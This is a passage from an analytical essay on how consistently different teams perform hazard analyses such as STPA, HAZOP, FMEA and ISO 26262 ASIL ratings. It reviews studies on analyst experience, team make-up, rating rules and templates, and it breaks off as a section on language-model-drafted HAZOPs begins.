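The recall scores are also less informative than they look. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner calculated recall by dividing the number of requirements from one method by the total from all three. The methods' mean scores add up to exactly 1, which suggests that either no two groups found the same requirement or the total counted duplicates separately. So a group's STPA score depended partly on how many requirements the other two groups wrote for the same system using fault trees and FMEA.

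The experiment came close to testing consistency between analysts. Within each group, the students compared their individual requirements and merged them into a common list. Seven people had applied one method to one system, but the paper gives results only for the merged lists.

### The regulators' trials

The closest thing to a comparison of independent STPA teams was a workshop at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in August 2021, described in Thomas (2021), *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC*. Staff formed random groups of two to eight people and applied STPA to two real nuclear industry systems, each with flaws that its original designers and reviewers had overlooked. The groups learned of these flaws only after handing in their results. They could ask an expert facilitator about the method.

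Every group identified real flaws, and Thomas observed that teams of about four or more people gave "the most consistent results", but he does not define consistency or give the number of groups, the number of UCAs they listed or the share they had in common. In an earlier seminar, participants each analysed another real system alone. The facilitator reviewed all the results, but the report again compares them with the known flaws, not with one another.

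Two groups can find the same known flaw and agree on almost nothing else. If each lists 30 UCAs and they share only the one that leads to the flaw, their overlap is 1 of 59 distinct UCAs, or less than 2%. The NRC result resembles the one from the ammonia benchmark, where every team found the worst accidents but the rest of their lists differed. The NRC result is useful evidence that STPA can lead newcomers to an important problem, which bears on validity more than on reproducibility.

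In their section of the report, the NRC staff wrote that they needed experience on a real project to learn how sensitive an STPA is to the competence of the people doing it. The 2023 follow-up project with the incomplete reactor documents had two teams but did not compare them. According to Gutierrez and colleagues, one team performed the analysis while the other learned the basics of STPA and watched.

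*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a similar trial run by aviation authorities. About 20 experts from the US Federal Aviation Administration, along with others from NASA and foreign and international aviation bodies, applied STPA individually and in groups. The organisers compared the findings with earlier safety assessments and real incidents, but report no comparison between teams.

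Thomas and Van Houdt write in an appendix to their report that other organisations reused an engine control system as a case study to measure, among other things, the consistency of STPA across practitioners with standard training. They say the practitioners consistently found the flaws, including a subtle one that could have been catastrophic. They don't report the number of practitioners, the success rate or how far the practitioners' findings overlapped.

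The engine case is still impressive evidence of validity. An STPA published in 2014 identified ways the control software could wrongly shut down both engines. Similar systems, which the authorities had approved without STPA, later did so in service, once in 2016 and once in 2018. In signal detection terms, these are hits on a few known flaws. Judging agreement would also require the rest of each analyst's list of unsafe control actions.

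### What STPA's proponents say about inconsistent results

Proponents mostly attribute poor results to poor use of the method. Thomas and Van Houdt write that STPA needs training, practice on real projects and usually an experienced facilitator, and that success is limited without them.

In *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, Thomas and Young (2026) report their audit of a government project in which talented engineers had spent years applying STPA to an information system without the expected results. They scored the work against SAE J3307, an industry standard that defines what an analysis must include to count as STPA. The team had fully addressed none of the standard's 70 items. It had mostly addressed one, partly addressed ten and not addressed 57, and the other two did not apply. The team, which had no formal training or experienced facilitator, used STPA's vocabulary but had skipped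 most of the required activities.

The standard appeared only in March 2025, so the engineers may have done much of their work before it existed. Thomas, who helped develop STPA, also has an interest in showing that the method was not at fault. Still, the audit gives good reason to think that two hazard logs labelled "STPA" may come from quite different procedures. If they do, a difference between them is weak evidence about STPA itself.

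Blaming poor results on incorrect use of STPA is circular if people do so only after a disappointing result, because successful projects then count in favour of STPA while failures are never counted against it. A standard can prevent this by letting an auditor check whether two teams followed the method before anyone compares their findings. If both teams pass and their UCAs still differ widely, incorrect use is no longer a good explanation.

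Proponents also object that few traditional hazard analysis techniques have been scientifically evaluated. *STPA Primer* makes this point and cites many experimental comparisons between those techniques and STPA. The objection is largely fair, given how few parallel HAZOPs and FMEAs researchers have published. But comparing STPA with FMEA can show only which method finds more, or whether they find different things, not whether a second STPA team would find the same things as the first.

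*Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* describes the missing study, which would compare the UCAs and loss scenarios of several analysts who independently apply STPA to the same system. The study is outside the paper's scope. It could also separate the effects of the diagram and the analysts. Two teams would each draw a control structure and derive UCAs from it, then swap diagrams and derive UCAs from the other team's. If the lists from the same diagram were similar and those from different diagrams were not, most of the disagreement would come from differences between the diagrams.

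## How expertise and team composition affect agreement

Even STPA teams that worked from the same diagram could disagree, because analysts differ in their knowledge of the system, training, profession and how well they work together. Researchers have measured the effects of experience, profession and group work in a few small experiments. Most claims about training, leaders, dominant personalities and tiredness are based on the judgement of people who run hazard meetings.

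### Knowledge of the system

*Safety Practice and its Practitioners* (2018) surveyed 96 safety practitioners, who tended to agree that experience, particularly of similar projects, improves the handling of hazards. This is an opinion about quality rather than consistency, as two experienced people could both do good work and still find different hazards.

*Process operator students' abilities to assess OSH risks* (Nenonen, Nenonen and Tappura, 2019) compared students with their teachers on a simpler task than HAZOP. Fifteen groups of two or three Finnish students training to operate process plants used a 28-item checklist to look for workplace hazards in their college laboratories. The groups found 13 hazards on average, while their teachers found 24. Groups of adult students with work experience found more than younger groups. Experience of risk assessment predicted the number found less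 reliably, since some groups with it found few hazards and some without it found many.

Six groups of students examined the same sheet mould and press. The published counts show that the only item all six identified was that the press could crush fingers. Pooled over all pairs of groups, the overlap was only about 28%. This figure may overstate agreement, because two groups could tick the same checklist item with different hazards in mind.

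The teachers listed 14 items for the press. The six student groups together listed 13 of these and seven more, including noise. Nenonen and colleagues suggest that the teachers left out noise because it was within the limit and people already had instructions to wear hearing protection. Experience can therefore lower agreement when experts omit hazards they consider under control. In one of Suokas's Finnish comparisons, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards.

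### Experience with the method

Banghart's *Investigation of Human Subjectivity during Failure Mode Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2016) tested whether experienced analysts rate failures more consistently, and whether extra information helps or distracts them. The 15 participants did FMEA in the aerospace industry. Four had at least ten years of experience with it, and the other 11 had one to nine.

Each participant worked alone on three systems of a generic fighter jet, in random order and a week apart. For each system they received a description and three failures, such as worn seals in a hydraulic actuator. They got no further data for the flight controls. For the landing gear, they also got accident and failure records unrelated to the three failures. For the hydraulics, the records included pump failures, which were relevant to one of the three. The table shows how often they chose each severity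 grade.

| System | Extra data | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight controls | None | 20 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Landing gear | Irrelevant | 15 | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| Hydraulics | Relevant | 10 | 9 | 11 | 9 |

The results cover only the severity step of the FMEA. Banghart supplied the failures, so participants could not disagree about which ones to list. Participants also described the effects in words, and the study design included a question about whether each failure needed mitigation, but the thesis reports no results for either step.

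The share of "catastrophic" ratings fell from 56% with no extra data to 36% with irrelevant data and 26% with relevant data. Only the difference between no data and relevant data was statistically significant (p = 0.01). Banghart concludes that more information makes analysts less cautious and apparently less consistent. Banghart, Babski-Reeves and colleagues (2018) reanalysed the same ratings in *Subjectivity in Failure Mode Effects Analysis (FMEA) Severity Classification* and report that participants were 4.53 times more likely to choose one of the top two grades when they had no data, but this figure is an odds ratio. The shares were 81% without data and about 50% with it.

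The systems may explain this difference as well as the data do. The flight controls included a tail surface described as critical in all phases of flight, while the hydraulic system had two pumps and the aircraft needed only one. Participants may have thought the hydraulic failures were less dangerous.

The evidence that agreement fell is weaker still, because the counts combine three different failures. If everyone called one failure catastrophic, another critical and the third marginal, the ratings would be evenly spread over three grades despite perfect agreement. The share of ratings that matched the most common grade for that failure could have been from 31% to 77% for the hydraulics and from 56% to 81% for the flight controls. These ranges overlap, so the published counts are not enough to determine whether agreement fell.

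The four experienced analysts chose "catastrophic" for 44% of their ratings and the others for 37%, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.50). This test compares how severe the ratings were, not how closely the analysts agreed. The experienced analysts could have reached 44% whether they gave identical ratings or disagreed about every failure. Even for severity, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 13 percentage points lower for experienced analysts to 29 points higher, and it would be wider if it accounted for each person having given several ratings.

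Banghart acknowledges that four experienced participants are too few. Most of the 15 participants were retired military aircraft maintainers, so even the "inexperienced" group knew a good deal about aircraft. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effect of knowing the system, and its result on experience with FMEA is inconclusive.

### Why experts may disagree

Experience raises agreement if it makes analysts better at finding the same hazards. Suppose that two analysts work independently and each has a probability *p* of finding any given hazard. Their expected overlap is then roughly

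p / (2 − p)

If experience raises *p* from 30% to 60%, the overlap rises from 18% to 43%.

Experience can reduce agreement between analysts because people learn from the incidents they happen to see. Suppose two beginners know the same ten obvious hazards, so their lists are identical. Ten years later each has learned ten more, only three of which are the same. Their lists are now twice as long, but the overlap has fallen from 100% to 48% (13 of 27 distinct hazards).

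Analysts who have experienced different incidents may also rate the same hazard differently. An engineer who has replaced hundreds of leaking seals at routine inspections may consider a worn seal a nuisance, while one who has investigated a crash that followed a leak may call it catastrophic. Both rely on real evidence, but they probably make different assumptions about whether maintenance staff will notice the leak. Banghart told participants to assume no maintenance, which removes one such difference.

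Banghart and colleagues also suggest that anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an initial value, affects ratings. They did not test this directly, since they did not give participants an initial rating to see whether it changed their answers. They recommend that teams consider severity before looking at the data, and suggest that starting from a high rating and requiring reasons for lowering it may help. If anchoring is strong, giving every team the same high starting point would make their ratings more alike, whether or not it made them more accurate.

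### Training in the method

The evidence on training is mostly feedback from trainees. In *HAZOP study training*, Tyler and Aspinall describe their own online course, which takes about 14 hours and includes two practice sessions with a tutor. More than 90% of users said they would definitely recommend it to a colleague, but Tyler and Aspinall report no test of whether users later found more hazards or agreed more with one another.

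Such a course could plausibly improve agreement, because students compare their choice of plant sections and guidewords with a recommended version, but it could also give everyone the same blind spots. The effect of training is hard to identify without a control group. In the FMEA of breast radiotherapy by Bright and colleagues, the second group of raters still scored well above the first after a short training session, but nobody knows how it would have scored without the training. A better experiment would train half of the teams and compare the overlap between trained teams with that between untrained teams.

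### Leaders, dominant members and tired teams

HAZOP practitioners consider the leader very important. In *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, Rushton, Gowers and colleagues argue from professional judgement that whether a HAZOP is complete depends critically on how skilfully the leader and team interpret the guidewords, some of which are ambiguous. Their survey of ten offshore operators found that most vetted leaders hired from outside, but only a minority restricted the choice to a list of named people.

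The comparison of Indonesian HAZOPs gives this view some support, because completeness varied with the leader's experience. But a good leader does not guarantee agreement. The same two facilitators ran both London hospital groups, and the groups' lists still differed widely.

In *HAZOP failure*, Feltoe (2013) describes from personal experience how meetings go wrong. A dominant member, particularly the leader's boss, can intimidate others into silence. A designer who argues that every deviation is impossible can keep hazards from being recorded. Feltoe suggests that the leader direct questions to particular people or have the dominant person take the minutes.

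If one person dominates the meeting, the hazard log may reflect that person's knowledge rather than the team's. Two teams with similar members could produce quite different logs because different people dominated. To measure this, researchers could ask members to write down hazards privately beforehand and then check whose entries reached the log.

Tiredness may have a similar effect. Feltoe recommends a first session of an hour and a half, then a break every hour, and finishing by mid-afternoon. Rushton and colleagues note that several guidewords can lead a HAZOP team to the same scenario, which gives the team more than one chance to find a hazard but also makes the work tedious. Some of the operators they surveyed limited the length or number of sessions to reduce fatigue, some left it to the leader to manage, and some had no controls.

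If attention declines during a study, teams that examine the same plant in different orders will tend to miss different hazards. These accounts do not measure the size of this effect. Feltoe considers most of these problems infrequent, but says it is common to allow too little time for a HAZOP or to start one before anyone has properly reviewed the design.

### Physicists and radiation therapists

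The evidence on professions is better. *Real-time gated proton therapy* describes an FMEA, done at the National Cancer Centre Singapore, of a treatment that tracks metal markers near the tumour and turns on the beam only when a marker is in the planned position. Three medical physicists rated 96 failures across the whole process. Three radiation therapists, who operate the equipment during treatment, rated the 47 failures in two parts of it. All six had a briefing on the rating scale.

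The physicists agreed well on severity, with intraclass correlations between 0.83 and 0.95 across the seven parts of the process. Their agreement on the RPN varied much more, from 0.46 for treatment planning to 0.95 for the scan used to plan the treatment.

Agreement fell when the researchers added the therapists' ratings. For the treatment itself, the correlation for detectability dropped from 0.89 to 0.30, and for occurrence from 0.80 to 0.46. For the earlier session that checks whether the system can track a patient's markers, the correlation for detectability dropped from 0.95 to 0.39. The paper gives no correlation for the therapists alone, so these figures do not show whether the therapists disagreed with the physicists or with one another.

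The published averages help separate the two for individual failures. In the table, the therapists' averages are calculated from those of the physicists and of all six raters. A high detectability score means a failure is hard to detect.

| Failure | Detectability: physicists | Detectability: therapists | Severity: physicists | Severity: therapists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient breathes irregularly | 6.3 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
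| Staff add up position shifts wrongly | 8.0 | 4.0 | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| Patient moves or bladder fills after the scan | 9.3 | 2.7 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Patient's body outline changes | 6.0 | 1.3 | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| System calculates the wrong shift | 9.3 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 7.0 |

The professions gave similar severity ratings but very different detectability ratings. For irregular breathing, all three therapists must have given a 3, since their average was 3 and nobody gave a lower score, so the disagreement on that failure was between the professions rather than among the therapists. These five failures come from the physicists' top ten, which over-represents failures they considered hard to detect, so the typical gap across all 47 failures is probably smaller.

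The therapists may well be right about some of these failures, because they set up the patient and watch the marker tracking during treatment. They could also overestimate what they would notice. The physicists' high agreement does not show which group is right, since the physicists may all be overlooking the same thing.

The choice of raters affected which failures looked urgent. Six failures in the treatment process were in the physicists' top ten, all with risk priority numbers (RPNs) above 125. Earlier radiotherapy studies had used that number as a cut-off. With the therapists included, four of the six fell below 125. Irregular breathing stayed at the top, although its RPN fell from 207 to 142.

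### Individuals and groups

In *Failure Modes and Effects Analysis* (2013), Guerrero and Bradley compared how well individuals and groups ranked failures. Groups did better, and combining people's separate rankings worked as well as having them reach a consensus. This result applies to ranking failures already on a list. Discussion might matter more for identifying failures, since one person's remark can remind another of a hazard.

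Averaging can also make teams agree more with one another, because individual quirks partly cancel out. If single raters have an intraclass correlation of ρ, the averages of separate teams of *n* raters have an expected correlation of

nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.4 and five raters per team, this gives 0.77. The formula assumes that all raters come from the same pool and score independently. If a dominant member sets the score, the team is effectively one rater and the correlation is still 0.4, which is another reason to collect scores before the discussion.

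### Similar teams and varied teams

A team of similar people will probably agree more readily than a varied one, but may cover less. Suppose that a process engineer and a truck driver each list hazards for a bay where trucks unload ammonia:

| Process engineer | Truck driver |
|---|---|
| Hose bursts | Hose bursts |
| Storage tank overfills | Truck drives off with the hose attached |
| Valve sticks open | Another vehicle hits the truck |

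The process engineer's and the driver's lists share one of five distinct hazards, an overlap of 20%. If a second process engineer replaced the driver and wrote the same list as the first, the overlap would be 100%. But the two lists would contain only three hazards between them, and neither engineer would have considered a moving vehicle. A company that judged its analysis by agreement would prefer the two engineers, even though the engineer and the driver found more hazards.

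The trade-off is much weaker when each team contains both professions. Suppose two teams each have an engineer and a driver who contribute the lists above. Both teams record all five hazards, so coverage and overlap are both high. In practice, engineers differ from one another, so the overlap would be lower, but two mixed teams should still agree more than a team of engineers and a team of drivers. Mixed teams have this advantage only if everyone speaks. If the engineer dominates one meeting, that team may record only three of the five hazards, and the overlap falls to 60%.

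The same reasoning applies to ratings. A team of the three Singapore physicists would score the detectability of irregular breathing at 6.3, while a team of the three therapists would score it at 3.0. Two teams that each combined three similar physicists with three similar therapists would both score it at about 4.7. Teams with the same mix of professions can therefore agree closely with each other even when the members within each team disagree sharply. The London groups had different mixes, which may account for part of the difference between their lists.

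## How rules, templates and fixed models affect agreement

Two teams with the same mix of professions can still set different boundaries or imagine different versions of the same accident. A company can prevent some of these differences by making certain choices for the teams in advance. Each of the aids below limits the choices at one step of the analysis and leaves other steps open.

| Aid | What the company decides | What the analysts still decide |
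|---|---|---|
| Guidewords or a checklist | Which questions to ask | What each question means for this system |
| Supplied system model | The boundary and level of detail | What can go wrong inside it |
| Wording template | The parts of each entry | Which circumstances to mention |
| Numerical anchors | Where one grade ends and the next begins | Which version of the event to rate |
| Forced enumeration | That every combination gets an answer | Whether the answer is "no hazard" |

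The choices that a checklist or fixed model leaves to analysts matter a good deal. The Finnish student groups used the same checklist, and the practitioners who analysed the Uber collision used the same control structure, but people in both studies still often disagreed.

Wording templates mainly remove differences that are unrelated to the system. Under the STPA handbook's template, every unsafe control action states the controller, the command, how the command goes wrong, the circumstances and the resulting hazard. An auditor can match two statements in this form more easily than phrases like "driver error" and "inadequate training".

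Forced enumeration requires the team to record a decision on every combination of command and guideword, so a reader can tell a rejected hazard from one that nobody thought of. Software can list combinations for the team, but a command missing from the diagram produces none.

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) reports on two assessors who used a fixed scale from 0 to 3 to score security controls in the same frozen snapshots of software. They gave the same score to 18 of 30 controls and were one level apart on another 11. Weighted kappa was 0.58 with linear weights and 0.73 with quadratic weights. Most disagreements concerned practices that the documentation described but that left no file or automatic check to inspect. The assessors did not also score the controls without the scale, so the scale's effect on agreement is unknown.

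### How three ratings become an ASIL

A gap of one level may sound harmless, but in the car industry it can change how engineers have to develop a system. Khastgir and colleagues summarise the classes for the three ratings that determine the ASIL, as the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 defines them:

| Class | Severity | Exposure to the situation | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Less than once a year for most drivers | At least 99% of people can avoid harm |
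| 2 | Severe injuries | A few times a year | At least 90% can |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | Once a month or more | Fewer than 90% can |
| 4 | (none) | Almost every drive | (none) |

Each scale also has a class 0, for example for events that injure nobody. The standard combines the other classes in a lookup table of 36 cells. Adding the three class numbers reproduces every cell. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Any lower total gives QM (quality management), for which ISO 26262 imposes no requirements.

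A disagreement of one class on any rating therefore moves the ASIL by one grade, unless both totals are too low to receive an ASIL. Suppose that two teams agree on E4 and C2 for a braking failure, but one expects severe injuries (S2) and the other expects deaths (S3). The first team gets ASIL B and the second gets ASIL C.

That difference affects how engineers test the software. At ASIL A and B, the standard recommends a back-to-back test, which compares the code's behaviour with that of its source model. At C and D it highly recommends the test, which adds considerable cost according to Khastgir and colleagues. Deliberately injecting faults into the software goes from recommended to highly recommended only at D. At the low end of the scale, an event rated E4 and C1 moves from QM to ASIL A when its severity rating changes from S1 to S2, so the standard's safety requirements begin to apply.

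Controllability can have an even larger effect. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compiles 3,000 industrial ratings of unintended drive force in a car. In one case, a pedestrian or cyclist crosses 33 metres ahead of a car that is travelling at 40 km/h and slowing down. Experts rated it E4, S3 and C1, which gives ASIL B. A team that chose C3 because it thought many drivers would fail to react in time would get ASIL D.

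### Three groups rate a driverless pod

Khastgir and colleagues tested whether written rules would make such ratings more consistent. Their 12 participants, from North America and Europe, had experience in automotive safety assessment. Eight were safety specialists who had taken part in international committee discussions on ISO 26262, and four were engineers who applied its principles in development. Nine worked for suppliers, two for carmakers and one in research.

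The system was a small driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h. It had an emergency stop button but no steering wheel, pedals or safety driver. The researchers supplied two hazardous events, "pod travels into pedestrian / cyclist" and "pod does unintended braking", so the groups could disagree about ratings but not about which hazards to list. The groups had to assume that ISO 26262 applied, although the pod had no driver to regain control.

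Three groups of four rated both events in four 25-minute rounds, reaching each rating by consensus. The organisers reshuffled the groups after rounds one and three but kept the same moderator at each table. They handed out rules for severity and controllability before round three. Because the groups were the same in rounds two and three, the researchers could compare each group's ratings before and after it received the rules.

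The severity rules used the type of obstacle and the speeds of the pod and the obstacle. The controllability rules used the strength of emergency braking, the distance to the obstacle, the time to collision and the pod's speed. There were no rules for exposure, because the researchers and independent experts expected everybody to choose E4.

| Round | Rules | ASILs for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | ASILs for unintended braking |
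|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | A, B, C | QM, A, B |
| 2 | No | QM, C, C | QM, A, A |
| 3 | Yes | Three different grades, up to two apart | Three different grades, up to two apart |
| 4 | Yes | Still up to two grades apart | A, A, A |

The widest gap came in round two, when one group rated the collision with a pedestrian QM and the other two rated it ASIL C. A QM rating would have left the pod's developers with no ISO 26262 requirements for this event, while ASIL C would have required much of the standard's most rigorous work.

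Khastgir and colleagues see the groups' ratings converging once they had rules, but the ratings support this only weakly. Comparing the three groups in pairs, for two events over two rounds, gives 12 comparisons. Groups agreed in two of the 12 comparisons without rules and in three with rules, all three in the final rating of unintended braking. Based on the differences described in the paper, the average gap between groups fell from 1.3 grades to 1.0.

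The groups agreed less on some of the separate ratings after they received the rules. In round two, all three groups had rated the collision with a pedestrian or cyclist S3. In both remaining rounds, with the rules, two groups rated it S2 and one rated it S3. Controllability ratings also varied more for both events.

All three groups gave unintended braking ASIL A, but one rated its severity S2 and the others S1. Since ASIL A needs severity, exposure and controllability ratings that total 7, the groups must also have differed on exposure or controllability in a way that offset the difference in severity. For example, S2, E4 and C1 give the same total as S1, E4 and C2.

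### Why the groups read the same rules differently

Khastgir and colleagues attribute much of the variation to missing context. They had shortened the rules to fit the workshop, leaving out factors such as the type of collision, the slope of the road and the country, so the experts made their own assumptions about them. The groups also started from different assumptions about the pod and the hazard.

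Analysts could easily reach different severity ratings under the same rules. If the pod hits a pedestrian at 20 km/h, the rating is S2 for someone standing almost still and S3 for someone walking at 4 km/h. At a pod speed of 14 km/h, the rating for the walking pedestrian is also S2. The description of the event gave neither speed. For unintended braking, the rules covered collisions with pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and infrastructure, but not a passenger falling inside the pod.

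Exposure was harder to rate consistently than the researchers expected. For the collision with a pedestrian or cyclist, it varied more between groups than severity or controllability did. Exposure counts as much as each of the other two ratings in the ASIL, so even perfect rules for severity and controllability could not have made the groups agree. Each group kept the same exposure ratings in rounds two and three, which is a small sign of repeatability, though the rounds were probably too close together for anyone to forget an answer.

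Two of the three groups thought the rules made the process more objective. The third said that the rules, and how their parameters fitted together, were open to interpretation. One group also said that people from different cultures perceive severity and exposure differently. Participants asked for more instructions and worked examples.

The researchers planned to add exposure rules and more context, and to keep revising the rules until the ratings fully converged. They recognised that the rules also had to be valid and planned to ask experts about this. Some of the controllability rules look wrong. With strong brakes, an obstacle under 6 metres away and less than a second to collision, a pod below 11 km/h gets C2 while one at 11–16 km/h gets C1, which implies that the faster pod is easier to control. The organisers had told participants not to question the rules' validity, and groups that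 followed this rule perfectly would have agreed on a doubtful answer.

The sample is also too small to show whether the rules worked. If three groups each picked one of three grades at random, they would all agree one time in nine. Across two events and two rounds, the chance of at least one full agreement would be about 38%. The groups weren't independent either, because people carried opinions from table to table and had rated the same events three times before the final round.

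No group did all four rounds without rules, so practice could explain any improvement. A follow-up workshop in Frankfurt, announced in Automotive IQ's *Workshop Invitation* (2017), was to use revised rules, but again only in the last two rounds. Giving half of the groups the rules from the start would separate the effect of the rules from that of practice.

### Detailed scenarios and simple formulas

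Analysts may agree more often if they receive a detailed scenario instead of a short description. Each case collected by Wu and colleagues specifies the manoeuvre, road layout, weather, visibility, and the road users' speeds and positions. After practising on difficult examples, two safety engineers independently reviewed each case and agreed on about 90% of the annotations.

This agreement is much higher than in the pod workshop, but the engineers had an easier task. They were reviewing material from earlier industrial analyses, so both could accept an existing rating that neither would have chosen alone. QM was also by far the most common grade, which raises the agreement expected by chance, and the paper gives no kappa to correct for this. Using detailed scenarios also moves part of the disagreement to an earlier step, when someone chooses which scenarios to rate.

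Wu and colleagues also wrote rules simple enough that any two people who apply them to the same case will get the same result. For controllability, the rating is C2 if the car has no driver or the other road user is within a preset safe distance, and C0 otherwise.

The rules' ratings match the experts' poorly. Wu and colleagues measured the match with macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrong labels and gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. The rules scored 0.44 for severity, 0.15 for controllability, 0.11 for exposure and 0.17 for the ASIL. For the person crossing 33 metres ahead, the experts chose C1, which the rules can never produce. The experts may be wrong in some cases, but a rule can be perfectly reproducible and still give poor ratings.

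A formula can also hide disagreement about its inputs. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes calculating controllability for highly automated vehicles as

C = min(3, T + Δ)

where T is a class from 0 to 3 for "transferability", the internal side of controllability, and Δ is a penalty that depends on how predictable the vehicle is. If the penalty is 1, teams that choose T = 1 and T = 2 get C2 and C3. Teams that choose T = 2 and T = 3 both get C3, because the formula cannot go any higher. They would appear to agree even though they had judged the vehicle differently.

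The industry publishes example ratings. SAE's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023) includes some for systems that control a vehicle's motion, but only for collision-related hazards. Kugler Maag, a consultancy, explains that examples like those in the German guide VDA 702 are not binding, because manufacturers remain responsible for assessing their own circumstances. This is a sensible reason not to prescribe ratings, but non-binding examples leave room for the disagreement seen in the pod workshop.

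### A ready-made control structure

STPA teams can diverge as soon as they draw the control structure, so giving them a ready-made one might improve agreement more than rating rules would. In *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, Diemert and Weber propose a ready-made control structure for systems that change their own configuration while running, such as a car that retunes its brake controller to suit the conditions.

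The diagram separates the managed system, here the brakes and their controller, from the managing system that retunes them. The managing system has four parts: a monitor that collects data, an analyser that works out the options, a planner that selects one and an executor that applies it. All four share a store of knowledge about the car and its surroundings. Analysts build the diagram in seven steps, adding detail where their system needs it.

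The analysts then classify each kind of change the system can make, which determines the minimum they have to consider:

- If the change does not affect safety functions, they consider whether the equipment that makes or measures it could interfere with those functions.
- If engineers have shown every brake setting to be safe in all conditions, analysts consider whether the system could apply a setting from outside the approved set.
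- If some settings are safe only on dry roads, they also consider whether the monitor could miss the start of rain.
- If the system creates new settings as it runs, they also consider whether it could be late in switching to a fail-safe configuration.

Two teams that follow this procedure should have at least some entries in common. But they can now also disagree about the classification. A team that wrongly believes every setting is safe in all conditions does not have to consider that the monitor might miss the rain. The minimum required entries also mostly concern the managing system, so they help less with ordinary brake failures. The diagram suits only systems built on this four-part pattern.

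Diemert and Weber applied the method themselves to three systems and found from 8 unsafe control actions for a water heater to 45 for an underwater vehicle. They report that the steps helped them organise their thinking and that they often had to return to the design documents. They did not test agreement between analysts, and they accept that others might produce widely different results.

### One analysis for many features

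A company can also avoid conflicting analyses by doing fewer of them. Somasundaram and Vijayakumar (2026) write in *Unique methodology to cluster and reuse the "Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment"* that carmakers usually analyse each electronic system or feature separately, so several teams may analyse the same underlying function and give similar features different ASILs.

Somasundaram and Vijayakumar propose a "platform" analysis for each group of vehicle-level functions, such as steering. Engineers link each feature to the functions it uses and reuse the safety goals already derived for those functions. Electric, hydraulic and electro-hydraulic steering would share one analysis. They estimate that this could reduce the number of analyses a carmaker needs from potentially more than 100 to fewer than ten.

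Reusing ratings makes them consistent because there is only one set, but that consistency is not evidence that another team would have chosen the same ratings. Reuse can also remove legitimate differences between features. An unwanted steering movement is less dangerous in a parking assistant at walking pace than in a lane-keeping system on a motorway. If both features inherit the same ASIL, engineers will do unnecessary work on one or too little on the other.

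A mistake in a platform analysis also affects more features. If ten analyses replace 100, a hazard missed in one of them is missed for about ten features, whereas one of ten separate teams might have noticed it. But doing fewer analyses could free staff for the second teams that Khastgir and colleagues considered impractical. A carmaker could have two independent teams do each of the ten platform analyses and still carry out only 20 analyses instead of 100.

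### When a template makes teams miss the same hazard

The main objection to shared templates is that everyone who uses one may overlook whatever it leaves out. An experiment from the 1970s, described in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), supports this concern. The researchers showed students a fault tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. Some students saw six main causes and an "all other problems" branch, while others saw only three of those causes and the same "other" branch. Each student estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch.

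Students with the full tree put 8% of failures under "other". One of the shortened trees left out starting problems, ignition problems and mischief, so that share should have risen to 47%, but it only doubled. Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience were almost as insensitive to the omissions. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged the car less likely to fail to start.

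*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* gives a somewhat better picture of expertise. People who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still did not fully allow for the missing branches. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested several explanations for the bias and identified availability as a broad problem. People judge likelihood by what comes easily to mind, and a cause that is not on the page comes to mind less easily. Participants in these experiments estimated probabilities rather than listing hazards, but a hazard team with an incomplete checklist faces much the same difficulty.

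An invented example shows how a template can affect agreement. Suppose a system has 40 hazards, and two teams working without a template each have a 60% chance of finding any given hazard. If both teams instead use a template that covers 30 of the hazards, each finds 90% of those 30 but only 10% of the other ten, because it concentrates on the template. The table shows the expected results.

| | No template | Shared template |
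|---|---|---|
| Hazards each team finds | 24 | 28 |
| Hazards both teams find | 14.4 | 24.4 |
| Overlap | 43% | 77% |
| Hazards found by at least one team | 33.6 | 31.6 |
| Capture-recapture estimate of the total | 40 | 32.1 |

With the template, the teams agree far more and each finds more hazards, but together they find fewer distinct ones. The capture-recapture estimate of missed hazards is also close to zero, although the teams have overlooked more than eight.

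The same figures are the best reply to the objection, because most companies employ one team per system, and one team finds more hazards with this template (28) than without it (24). The template would leave a single team worse off only if it distracted them from more hazards than it helped them find.

Another reply is that a company can correct a written omission. If an accident reveals a hazard missing from the checklist, the company can add a line that will prompt every later team to consider it, whereas a gap in an expert's memory may go unnoticed until that expert retires. This works only if the company learns of the accident and somebody maintains the checklist.

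Adding a row for "anything else" is a weaker remedy, because the shortened fault trees already had one. Members could instead write down hazards privately before they see the template, so that it adds to their ideas without limiting them. A company that can afford two teams could give the template to only one. In the example, these two teams would together find about 35 hazards, more than two teams with the template or two without it, although their overlap would be only about 48%.

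## Language models as hazard analysts: agreement between runs and between models

A company that cannot spare the staff for a second team could instead use a language model, software trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026) describes a workflow that drafts about 200 rows of a HAZOP worksheet in 20 minutes. At that speed, a company could produce ten drafts in an afternoon. They would probably be worth much less than the work of ten teams, because models tend to repeat their mistakes from one run to the next, and models from different vendors tend to share many of the same mistakes.

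### How a model drafts an analysis

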